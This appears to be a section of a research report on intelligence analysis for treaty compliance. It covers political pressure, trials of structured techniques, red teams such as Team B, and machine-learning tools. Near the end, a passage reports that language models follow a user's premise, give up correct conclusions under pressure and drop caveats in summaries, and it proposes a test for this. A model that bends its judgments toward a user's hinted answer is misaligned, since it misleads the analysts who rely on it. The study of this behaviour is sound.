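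The effects on analysts' work are harder to measure. *CIA Concerns* (Outside the Beltway, 2026) quotes a report in *The Atlantic* that many more CIA employees than before told the agency's ombudsman in a survey that political influence was undermining objectivity. The survey was voluntary and unpublished, and outsiders don't know how many people answered it. *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Bill Pulte, who became acting director of national intelligence after Gabbard resigned in June 2026, soon removed about 50 people from the office. A source told CBS News that the people removed had no tasks or outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*).

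Banco and Landay (2026) report in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA has stopped writing joint assessments with the National Intelligence Council. They trace the change to a feud between the CIA and Gabbard's office. Policymakers now receive fewer reports that combine the agencies' views, so they have fewer chances to see where the agencies disagree.

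### Pressure to stay silent

Supporters of an agreement may also want to avoid finding violations. In the foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), from a think tank sceptical of arms control, Keith Payne argues that American governments come to value the negotiating process for its own sake, and so are reluctant to accuse anyone of breaking the rules. He adds that, having oversold an agreement to the public, they do not want to admit that it is failing. Rovner describes the same overselling, but with the opposite effect.

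The history of the INF Treaty gives this argument some support. Officials quoted by The New York Times in January 2014 said it was clear by the end of 2011 that a new Russian missile posed a compliance concern. The Obama administration first raised the concern with Moscow in 2013 and publicly found a violation in July 2014. The administration had a motive to wait because it wanted to save the treaty.

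The delay also had a technical cause. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 that Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one. The treaty allowed a long-range test from a fixed launcher if the missile was not meant for ground-based deployment. To show a violation, analysts had to establish that both sets of tests involved the same missile. Reluctance may have affected when the administration spoke, but it did not prevent the finding.

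Pakistan is a test of whether political pressure can do more than keep officials silent, although the pressure there came from a covert war and not a treaty. In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan rebels, but by law, aid to Pakistan came to depend on the president certifying that it did not have a nuclear weapon. In 1991 the Senate committee examined allegations that intelligence officials had slanted or withheld evidence about Pakistan's programme to protect the Afghan operation.

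Gates testified that policymakers had felt "a great deal of discomfort" with the CIA's analysis but had never pressed him to change it. He said they had asked analysts to choose their words carefully, which he took as a request for precision. The committee found no evidence that Gates or other senior intelligence officials had deliberately misled Congress. It said its staff had found evidence for some of the other allegations but did not specify which. It was still investigating.

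According to Gates, the certification depended largely on whether Pakistan had assembled a weapon. Presidents could therefore keep certifying while Pakistan advanced the rest of its programme. A government can protect an agreement in the same way, by reading the rule so narrowly that accurate intelligence never establishes a violation.

Officials do sometimes deliver news that threatens an agreement. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran unwilling to make nuclear concessions, CIA director warns, citing US intelligence* reports that in June 2026 CIA Director Ratcliffe told Trump that Iran was unwilling to make nuclear concessions, shortly before Trump announced a deal with Tehran. Trump was entitled to go ahead, just as a president may decide to keep an agreement despite a 60% chance that the other side is cheating. Analysts politicize the finding if they report that chance as 20% to make the president's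 decision easier.

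## Do structured techniques and red teams reduce these errors?

After the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure over Iraq, Congress and the agencies tried to change how analysts reason. A 2004 law required US agencies to use structured analytic techniques, written step-by-step procedures meant to expose assumptions and reduce bias. Managers also assign people to argue against a judgment before it reaches policymakers. The agencies adopted these methods with little proof that they work. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, noted that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation.

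### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

The best-known technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book, he calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Analysts who use it look for evidence against each explanation, because evidence that fits a favourite explanation often fits its rivals too. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the technique in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. In their version, an analyst works through eight steps:

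1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove items that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column, and tentatively favour the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero.
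6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events to watch for.

Suppose a small tremor near a nuclear test site was either a secret test or an earthquake. An analyst might fill in the matrix like this:

| Evidence | Secret test | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Compression waves were strong compared with shear waves | 2 | −2 |
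| The source was shallow | 1 | −1 |
| Vehicles gathered at the test site that week | 1 | −1 |
| Total of negative ratings | 0 | −4 |

The matrix points to a secret test, but an earthquake may still be far more probable. Suppose 1% of such tremors are tests and the rest are earthquakes. The wave pattern appears in 50% of tests and 10% of earthquakes, a likelihood ratio of 5. A shallow source appears in 80% of tests and 40% of earthquakes, and vehicles appear in 60% of tests and 30% of earthquakes, so each of these clues has a ratio of 2. If the clues are independent, then among 10,000 tremors all three will appear together in 24 of the 100 tests and about 119 of the 9,900 earthquakes. A tremor with all three clues therefore has about a 17% chance of being a test (24 out of 143).

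ACH has no instruction to consider how rare tests are. An analyst could add a row for their rarity and rate it −2 for a test, but the earthquake hypothesis would still score worse, at −4 to −2, because the scale has no rating strong enough for odds of 99 to 1. If the analyst also rated the two weaker clues as neutral, the hypotheses would tie. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the analyst's ratings, and ACH offers little guidance on how to choose them.

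The scoring rule also ignores supporting evidence. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, four of five items strongly support one hypothesis and the fifth strongly contradicts it. The rule ranks a rival hypothesis with almost no support higher, because the one item that contradicts it does so only mildly.

### What the trials found

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) asked 24 employees of a research organization what caused the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. (Paul Lehner was lead author of the version the team published in 2008.) The participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and stated their confidence in three explanations after each round. Half used ACH. The researchers measured whether participants gave more weight to new evidence when it supported an explanation they already favoured.

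People who were more confident in an explanation tended to rate later evidence as stronger support for it, whether or not they used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The correlation between confidence and rating was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people who had never worked as intelligence analysts, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among those who had, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. ACH may help novices, but each of these four groups had only five to seven people.

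Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami ran a larger trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, who averaged 14 months in the job. The researchers randomly assigned half to learn and use ACH, and let the rest work however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the right answer with Bayes' rule, treating the traits as independent.

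The analysts who used ACH missed the correct probabilities by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others. Random numbers would have missed by 33. The difference between the groups was 0.43 standard deviations, a medium effect, but in a sample this small it could be due to chance. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

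ACH did help analysts get much better at recognizing which traits were informative. Their ratings of each trait's usefulness had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of its value, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But their probability estimates were no better, perhaps because ACH has analysts judge the evidence one row at a time and then combine it by a crude rule.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work:

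| | ACH | No technique |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Tested whether the conclusion was sensitive to assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Analysts' neglect of population shares, the base rates in this problem, is the most worrying result for compliance work because violations, like secret tests, may be rare. The trial also shows that teaching analysts a technique does not ensure that they follow it. Only 5 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group based their choice solely on contrary evidence, as the method requires. Most weighed evidence on both sides, as did most Dutch analysts in an experiment without ACH training. The trial therefore tested ACH as newly trained analysts use it, and the method might perform differently if they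 followed it exactly.

Real reports seldom contain exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence, such as a "likely" finding from a background check and claims from informants graded for reliability. The participants judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The six cases formed three pairs, and both cases in a pair had the same evidence but with the labels "gang member" and "street artist" swapped. A consistent person would give matching answers. Participants' answers differed by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without, a small gap of borderline statistical significance.

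Participants had also said beforehand what probability they attached to each phrase and grade, so the researchers could calculate the answer that each person's own figures implied. Using ACH did not bring people's answers any closer to those implied probabilities. Both groups were too cautious. Their answers were an average of 13 percentage points from 50%, while their own figures implied answers 33 points away. ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim with a 50% chance of being true should have had no effect on their ratings, but it had about a third as much effect as a claim that was certainly true.

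Karvetski and Mandel describe two other experiments. In one, by Martha Whitesmith, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. In the other, ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. An analyst who did this would give a fabricator's story extra weight each time it arrived through a new channel.

Mandel worked on most of these studies, so they are not fully independent. But separate work by Cheikes and by Whitesmith also found no reliable benefit for analysts or people like them. The evidence that ACH makes judgments worse is weaker, because the harmful effects were mostly small or uncertain.

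Three recent experiments tested aids to analysis, but none tested whether ACH helps human analysts judge compliance. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)*, a 2023 conference paper, reports that a method for defining the question helped people notice critical information and improved their accuracy. In *Memory Techniques in the Intelligence Community*, Herr (2025) found that memory training helped people recall key details from intelligence reports. *Before the Action* (2026) compares 15 language models on 988 cases with and without a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH.

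### The case for keeping the techniques

Heuer recommended ACH partly because it leaves a record of what analysts considered and how they reached their conclusion. A manager can look at the matrix and ask why an analyst scored a piece of evidence −2. Such a record would have helped after the yellow rain affair, when it was hard to establish how officials had weighed the pollen evidence.

An audit trail is useful only if it reflects the reasoning behind the conclusion. In the British trial, 9 of the 25 ACH users gave answers that did not match their matrices. The researchers could check the reasoning of 16 analysts who did not use ACH, and all 16 reached conclusions that matched it. A reviewer who relied on the matrices would have misunderstood how more than a third of the ACH users reached their answers.

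In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson defends structured techniques on grounds other than accuracy. He argues that they make analysts name warning signs in advance, which helps them recognize weak signals and resist hindsight. He also argues that the techniques give commanders a shared way to interpret ambiguous situations. A list of warning signs could have helped the analysts who kept waiting for one more sign before the 1973 war, if they had agreed in advance which sign would be enough.

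Defenders of ACH also object that the laboratory tasks were too clear-cut. Mandel and colleagues accept this, but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a less clear one. That answer is convincing about weighing evidence, especially since ACH also failed to help with the vaguer evidence in the graffiti cases. But the researchers gave participants the hypotheses, so the trials could not show whether ACH helps analysts think of one that everybody has overlooked. In 2002 the overlooked hypothesis was that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons but was still obstructing inspectors.

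An analyst can list alternative explanations and ask what each predicts, which is the useful part of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), without adding up the scores. But an analyst who does this can still misread the evidence. Officials who thought the Soviets had added pollen to a poison would have rated the pollen as consistent with a weapon, and their mistake would have carried over into the ACH matrix.

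Another structured technique, the key assumptions check, has analysts write down what must be true for a judgment to hold. It addresses the Iraq failure more directly, but writing an assumption down is not enough. The agencies wrote down a central assumption about Saddam in 1993 and did not then question it.

There is better evidence for a simpler exercise, in which people imagine how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. Dhami and colleagues cite research in which this made people less inclined to dismiss contrary evidence. An analyst could apply the exercise to an inspection by deciding before the visit what an empty building would mean. Dhami and colleagues also cite a training video game that reduced confirmation bias for at least two months.

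### Training, correction and averaging

Probability training addresses the weakness in the tremor matrix because it teaches analysts to start from the base rate. Mandel trained intelligence analysts to draw trees of whole numbers, sorting an imaginary group of cases first by what is true and then by what the evidence shows. Before the training, only 53% consistently chose the answer they had rated more probable across eight problems. Afterwards, 83% did, according to Karvetski and Mandel. Even the two-minute warning about overconfidence in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* improved officials' scores. These results are encouraging, but choosing consistently is only part of accuracy, and neither study shows that the benefit lasts in daily work.

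Managers can also correct estimates after analysts have made them. Suppose an analyst gives four mutually exclusive explanations chances of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%. Subtracting 5 points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, the closest set of numbers that adds up to 100%. This correction cut the average error of the 50 British analysts from 23 points to 15. Dividing each estimate by the total instead cut it to 13.

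The correction takes little effort, but its benefit is limited. It is most useful when analysts compare several explanations, such as an earthquake, a mine blast, a chemical explosion and a nuclear test. When the same analysts judged only whether the man was friendly or hostile, their two probabilities already added up to nearly 100%, so there was little to correct.

Averaging the corrected estimates of all 50 analysts brought the error down to 9 points, 61% below the original. Most of the gain came from averaging just two or three analysts, so an agency would not need 50. Part of the improvement came from averaging itself, which reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount. But the averages also ranked the four tribes more accurately as the group grew, which did not happen with random numbers, so the analysts' estimates contained some shared knowledge.

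Averaging estimates removes only the errors that differ from person to person. The American agencies' three competing estimates of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 average about 133, but the true number was about four. Averaging could not remove the assumption the agencies shared. In 2002, averaging the agencies' views on Iraq's chemical weapons would likewise have produced a confident and false answer.

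A prediction market is another way to combine judgments. Participants trade on the outcome of a question, and the price serves as a probability. Mandel and colleagues cite a study in which forecasts from a classified market for US analysts were substantially more accurate than conventional intelligence reports. This comparison is uncertain because the reports rarely gave numbers, so readers had to guess the probabilities they implied. A market also needs questions that resolve within a reasonable time. "Will inspectors find undeclared uranium by June?" would work, but "Did China conduct a nuclear test in 2020?" may never have an agreed answer.

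Agencies can also adjust estimates for past overconfidence or underconfidence, but they need a track record to know which way to adjust. More extreme probabilities would have improved the Canadian unit's overly cautious forecasts but worsened the estimates of Friedman's overconfident officials. Because so few compliance cases have a clear answer, managers may have to rely on analysts' records on other questions, such as whether a missile test will happen this month.

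*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues for combining forecasting methods with structured techniques. This seems sensible if the techniques help analysts identify explanations and assumptions, and the forecasting methods supply the probabilities.

### Devil's advocates and red teams

A devil's advocate argues against a judgment even if they agree with it. A red team is assigned to challenge a judgment or argue from the adversary's position. Agencies can also set up competing teams, which study the same evidence and write separate assessments.

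Devil's advocates are easy to ignore, because everyone knows that objecting is their job. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, groups produced more original ideas when a member truly disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence created a permanent unit to argue against accepted assessments. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack surprised Israel. This failure shows that an official sceptic is not enough, though the unit may still have been useful, since nobody can count the mistakes it prevented.

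A challenge changes the probability that a finding is wrong only if the challengers are more likely to object to wrong findings than to correct ones. Suppose a finding has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a capable red team would report a serious flaw in 90% of wrong findings and 20% of correct ones. If the team reports a serious flaw, the chance that the finding is wrong rises to 53%. If it looks for one and finds none, the chance falls to 3%. A team that objects to 95% of wrong findings and 95% of correct ones leaves the chance at 20%.

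### Team B

The best-known competing team studied Soviet military power in 1976. Critics such as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had argued that US intelligence kept underestimating the Soviet missile build-up. They had a point, because the agencies had estimated too few missiles for much of the 1960s, after the earlier "missile gap" had proved exaggerated. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, proposed that independent experts write a rival estimate. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, resisted the idea, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it.

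Three outside teams had access to the secret evidence. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic objectives. The name "Team B" usually refers to the third team. Its members included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, and Paul Wolfowitz, an official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The organizers chose people who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did, as Team B's report acknowledged, and nobody set up a team of people who took a milder view.

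Team B argued that the official estimators had counted weapons carefully but neglected what the Soviet Union wanted them for. In its view, they had assumed that Moscow accepted mutual deterrence as Washington did, when Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Later evidence gave its claims mixed support at best:

| Team B's view in 1976 | Later evidence |
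|---|---|
| American estimators mirror-imaged Soviet nuclear doctrine | Largely fair: Soviet military planners did prepare to fight a nuclear war |
| Soviet leaders thought they could win such a war | Doubtful: former Soviet officials later said the leadership expected a catastrophe |
| The Soviet Union could have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had about 235 |
| It might already have deployed a way to find submarines without using sound | It had put wake sensors on some submarines, but no known system could reliably find American missile submarines |
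| It was making an enormous effort on beam weapons against missiles | American scientists who visited a suspected laser weapon site in 1989 found lasers far too weak for the task |

The claim about submarines shows how Team B reasoned. It had found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for detecting submarines without relying on sound. But it thought the Soviets had worked on the problem for so long that this absence was hard to understand, and suggested that a system might already be in service. American analysts later treated missing evidence about Iraq in much the same way.

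In November 1976 Team B debated Team A, the agencies' own estimators. Several of the estimators were junior analysts, and Pipes, Nitze and the others on Team B argued better than they did. The debate tested seniority and skill in argument more than it tested which team was right. The official estimate that winter was more pessimistic than earlier ones, though participants disagree about how much Team B influenced it. Someone also leaked the dispute to the press, and opponents of détente and arms control used it to support their case.

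A Senate subcommittee concluded in 1978 that the choice of members had effectively decided the outcome of the Team B exercise on Soviet objectives. It saw more value in the teams that had worked on technical questions. In 1989 a CIA review found that the agencies' estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had generally exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its missile and bomber forces. If so, Team B had been pushing the agencies to exaggerate even more.

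Team B's criticism of mirror imaging was still useful. But its members based worst-case estimates of Soviet weapons on a plausible view of Soviet intentions. They could have shown how Soviet military writings differed from American assumptions without predicting how many bombers Moscow would build.

### The reactor in Syria

American agencies tested a judgment more carefully in 2007. That spring Israel gave the United States photographs taken inside a large building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The photographs seemed to show a nuclear reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. American analysts had already noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was. Syria was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so building a reactor in secret would be a serious compliance matter.

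With the Iraq failure in mind, officials asked a separate group of analysts to explain the evidence on the assumption that there was no reactor. According to Michael Hayden, then CIA director, their best alternative was that Syria had built a fake one. This was a much better test than Team B because the group had a specific question and could have succeeded. If the building had been a power station, a water-treatment plant or a missile factory, it would have contained different equipment.

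The agencies also rated their confidence in each claim separately. Hayden has said they had high confidence that the building was a reactor, medium confidence that North Korea had built it, and low confidence that it was part of a nuclear weapons programme. They thought it was likely meant for weapons, but they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium or any work on a warhead. President George W. Bush declined to bomb the site, and Israel destroyed it that September. The IAEA found particles of processed uranium there in 2008 and concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria denied that it was a reactor.

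The red team deserves little credit for the correct answer, since the photographs were so good that the original analysts would probably have reached it anyway. The published details also come mostly from officials with an interest in showing that they had learned from Iraq. But the exercise gave Bush a reason to trust the finding about the reactor, and the separate confidence levels kept him from extending that trust to the claim about weapons.

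### When a challenge is worth having

A red team needs to see the underlying evidence, including doubts about the sources. A team that received only the finished reports on Curveball would not have known that no American had properly vetted him. Agencies often restrict such details to protect sources, so they may have to give a few red team members unusual access or accept a weaker review.

The challengers also need knowledge that the original team lacks. On the aluminium tubes, one engineer who knew the Iraqi rocket would have been more useful than a panel of generalists. Outside specialists provided such knowledge about the 1997 tremor under the Kara Sea. But independence also matters, since outside experts shared the agencies' mistaken belief that Iraq would not use electromagnetic separation.

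A government can more easily act on a challenge to its analysts' judgment before it makes a public accusation, when the challenge only takes some time. After that, accepting the challenge means admitting a mistake, as it would have for the American and British governments in early 2003.

Managers should choose challengers for their knowledge and record of accuracy, without knowing which conclusion the challengers will reach. If they ask one team to argue that a violation occurred, they should ask another to argue for compliance from the same evidence. They should also write down beforehand what would change the finding, such as an innocent use that fits all the equipment or a second seismic station's recording of an earthquake's waves. Without such a standard, managers can accept the objections they like and dismiss the rest on the grounds that red teams are supposed to object.

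## Do machine-learning tools make compliance judgments better or worse?

Many analysts now use machine-learning tools, programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A classifier, for example, learns from satellite images that people have labelled, then picks out new images that may show a missile launcher. Other classifiers sort seismic signals. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can translate and summarize reports, suggest explanations and draft assessments. Classifiers mainly affect which evidence an analyst sees, while language models can also affect how the analyst interprets it.

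### What agencies and inspectorates use

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, uses a system called Maven to find objects in them. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reported that Maven had 20,000 active users across the armed services and military commands. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the system's goals and achievements, but average accuracy is a poor measure of how well it finds rare objects. Some of the agency's products now reach readers without any human having worked on them, and Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* describes the standard notice that labels them.

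In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the CIA plans to give analysts AI tools that will help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Ellis said these tools would not do the analysts' thinking. But an analyst who starts from a drafted judgment may stick to its conclusion, as people in the blurred-picture experiment stuck to their first guess.

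A chat tool at the State Department, which prepares the yearly compliance report, has reached 62,000 employees, according to the federal Technology Modernization Fund. The fund describes time saved on research and drafting in general, which does not show that officials use the tool to judge compliance.

International inspectors have a lot of material to review. In 2025, the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a summary of a January 2025 workshop, reports that AI already helps the agency's staff review footage and decide which public information to read first, but cannot replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a country's compliance.

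Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is introducing a more specialized tool to review surveillance footage from nuclear plants. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool can cut the events needing close manual review over six months from 700 to 11. It combines a general vision model with a small classifier that inspectors train themselves (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, 2026). Each camera needs its own classifier because equipment and activities differ so much between facilities.

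The Joint Research Centre, which built the tool, says it still catches everything that matters. Inspectors can check this for ordinary events, such as the movement of a fuel container, because the cameras record many of them. But inspectors have few, if any, real diversions of nuclear material to test it on.

*A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) reports that machine learning has also made it much easier to tell explosions from earthquakes, because the programs use fine details of the waves. The test-ban organization in Vienna (CTBTO) has been exploring such methods, for instance at its *HPC Workshop for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* in May 2026. The gains may not extend to very small events near Lop Nur, where the known explosions were all far larger. Training a classifier on explosions elsewhere could repeat the mistake analysts made when they applied Nevada's curve to Soviet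 tests.

### Ten violations among 100,000 sites

Suppose an agency uses a classifier to screen 100,000 sites, of which 10 contain violations. The classifier flags 90% of the sites with violations and 1% of the innocent sites. It will flag 9 of the 10 sites with violations and about 1,000 of the 99,990 innocent sites, so a flagged site has only a 0.9% chance of containing a violation. A flag is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of a violation by 90, but innocent sites outnumber sites with violations by about 10,000 to one.

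The classifier is still very useful. If analysts have time to examine about 1,000 sites and choose them at random, they have roughly a 10% chance of including a violation. If they examine the flagged sites instead, they will include nine violations. Each flagged site has a 0.9% chance of being a violation, which is far too low to justify an accusation but may be enough to justify taking another photograph.

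The agency can then check the flagged sites against a different kind of evidence, such as shipping records. Suppose this check also catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, and that its errors are independent of the classifier's. It will flag about 8 of the 9 violations and about 10 of the 1,000 innocent sites, so a site that both checks flag has about a 45% chance of containing a violation.

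A second classifier trained on the same images would achieve much less. If the first one mistakes a certain type of fertilizer plant for a weapons plant, the second probably will too. The table assumes that a second check with shared errors flags all nine of the violations that the first one caught:

| Second check | Violations flagged twice | Innocent sites flagged twice | Chance of a violation |
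|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Repeats 10% of the first tool's false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Repeats 50% of the first tool's false alarms | 9 | 500 | 2% |

In every row, the second check could still have a false-alarm rate of 1% across all innocent sites, so an agency that tested each tool separately would find nothing wrong with either.

Checking only the flagged sites cannot find the tenth violation. The agency could instead run both tools on every site and investigate every alarm. If the tools' errors were independent, this would catch 99% of violations on average but double the false alarms to about 2,000. If the same camouflage defeats both tools, the agency would get the extra false alarms and still miss the violation.

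Missed violations are also hard to count. The classifier clears nearly 99,000 sites, one of which contains a violation, so an inspector who visited 1,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Managers could learn more by adding realistic simulated violations to the images and counting how many the classifier flags. This test would not show how well the classifier detects violations concealed in ways the testers hadn't thought of.

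### Which past errors could the tools have prevented?

A wider search might have helped before India's nuclear tests in 1998, when nobody had looked at much of the material American agencies had collected. A classifier could have searched all of it and shown an analyst the images that most resembled earlier test preparations. It might still have failed, because India was hiding the signs it knew satellites could see.

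Software can also treat evidence more consistently than people do. In 2002 analysts mistook an increase in satellite coverage of Iraq for an increase in Iraqi activity. A program that counted lorries per photograph would have avoided this error if somebody had given it the record of coverage. But consistency helps only if the rule is right. In the 1980s American officials applied the same wrong seismic correction to one Soviet nuclear test after another, and so overestimated the yields of them all.

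Language models can help analysts generate rival explanations quickly. Before the Iraq war, American agencies neglected the explanation that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons. An analyst today could ask a model why a ruler without weapons might obstruct inspectors and get ten reasons within a minute. Some would be poor, but the analyst could quickly discard those. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, quoted in *Spies adopt AI but doubts arise about its reliability*, lists "novel ideas and insights" among AI's benefits for analysts. But managers in 2002 who would have dismissed a colleague's suggestion that Saddam had disarmed might also have dismissed it from a machine.

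### Do people trust the tools too much or too little?

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. A person may act on a false alarm, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting the output of a tool that deserves trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

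Horowitz and Kahn published an earlier experiment in 2024 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were more likely than people who knew a lot to over-rely on the advice.

In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These figures seem to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers'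 statistical model gives error rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

Cadets also paid attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when they learned that the adviser had been tested extensively, and 4.6% of the time when testing was still going on. The public's rates barely differed between the two cases. But cadets followed human analysts almost as often as the AI, so some of their errors may have come from deferring to advice of any kind.

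Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably misleading as evidence of serious algorithm aversion. Only about half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all trials would be about nine-tenths of the trials with correct advice. But the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds without advice, so many of the apparent rejections must have come from people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

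West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The comparison does not prove that training made the difference, because the two groups took part three years apart and the cadets had chosen a military career. The experiment also could not test whether people overlook problems when a tool raises no alarm. This is a serious gap for compliance work, because a classifier may clear 99,000 sites that nobody then examines.

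A larger study of military personnel found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli personnel, using a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets (abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, according to one of the researchers (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). This preference was strongest when the strike threatened a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

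The Israeli experiments measured willingness to approve a strike, not accuracy in judging facts. Preferring a human source is a mistake only if the AI is at least as reliable. More detail might also make people accept a wrong recommendation as readily as a right one.

Working conditions may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An expert may therefore check a tool's output carefully when there is time to study one important site, but become careless after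 hundreds of false alarms.

### Agreeable answers and lost caveats

Officials in Friedman's survey tended to overrate whichever possibility a question named. A language model can strengthen this bias, because its answers often follow the user's premise. If an analyst asks for evidence that a plant is violating a treaty, the model may list suspicious signs and leave out innocent explanations. A colleague who asks for evidence of compliance may get an equally persuasive list from the same file.

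*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) treats reaching a correct conclusion and keeping it under pressure as separate abilities. It argues that most benchmarks measure only the first, so an organization that chooses the highest-scoring model may get one that easily abandons correct conclusions. The researchers test both abilities on artificial data with known answers.

An agency could run a similar test on compliance cases. Two analysts would give the model the same evidence, but one would hint that the country was guilty and the other that it was innocent. If the hint of guilt raised the model's estimate of a violation from 30% to 60%, it would have had the same effect as real evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.5.

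Summaries create a different problem, because a shorter text has less room for caveats. People already lose them, as CIA officers did when they passed criticism of Curveball up through the agency. Language models could make this worse by making it easy to summarize summaries. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a particular caveat, the caveat has a 59% chance of surviving five rounds. Software could also help by checking each summary against the original and alerting an editor when a caveat is missing.

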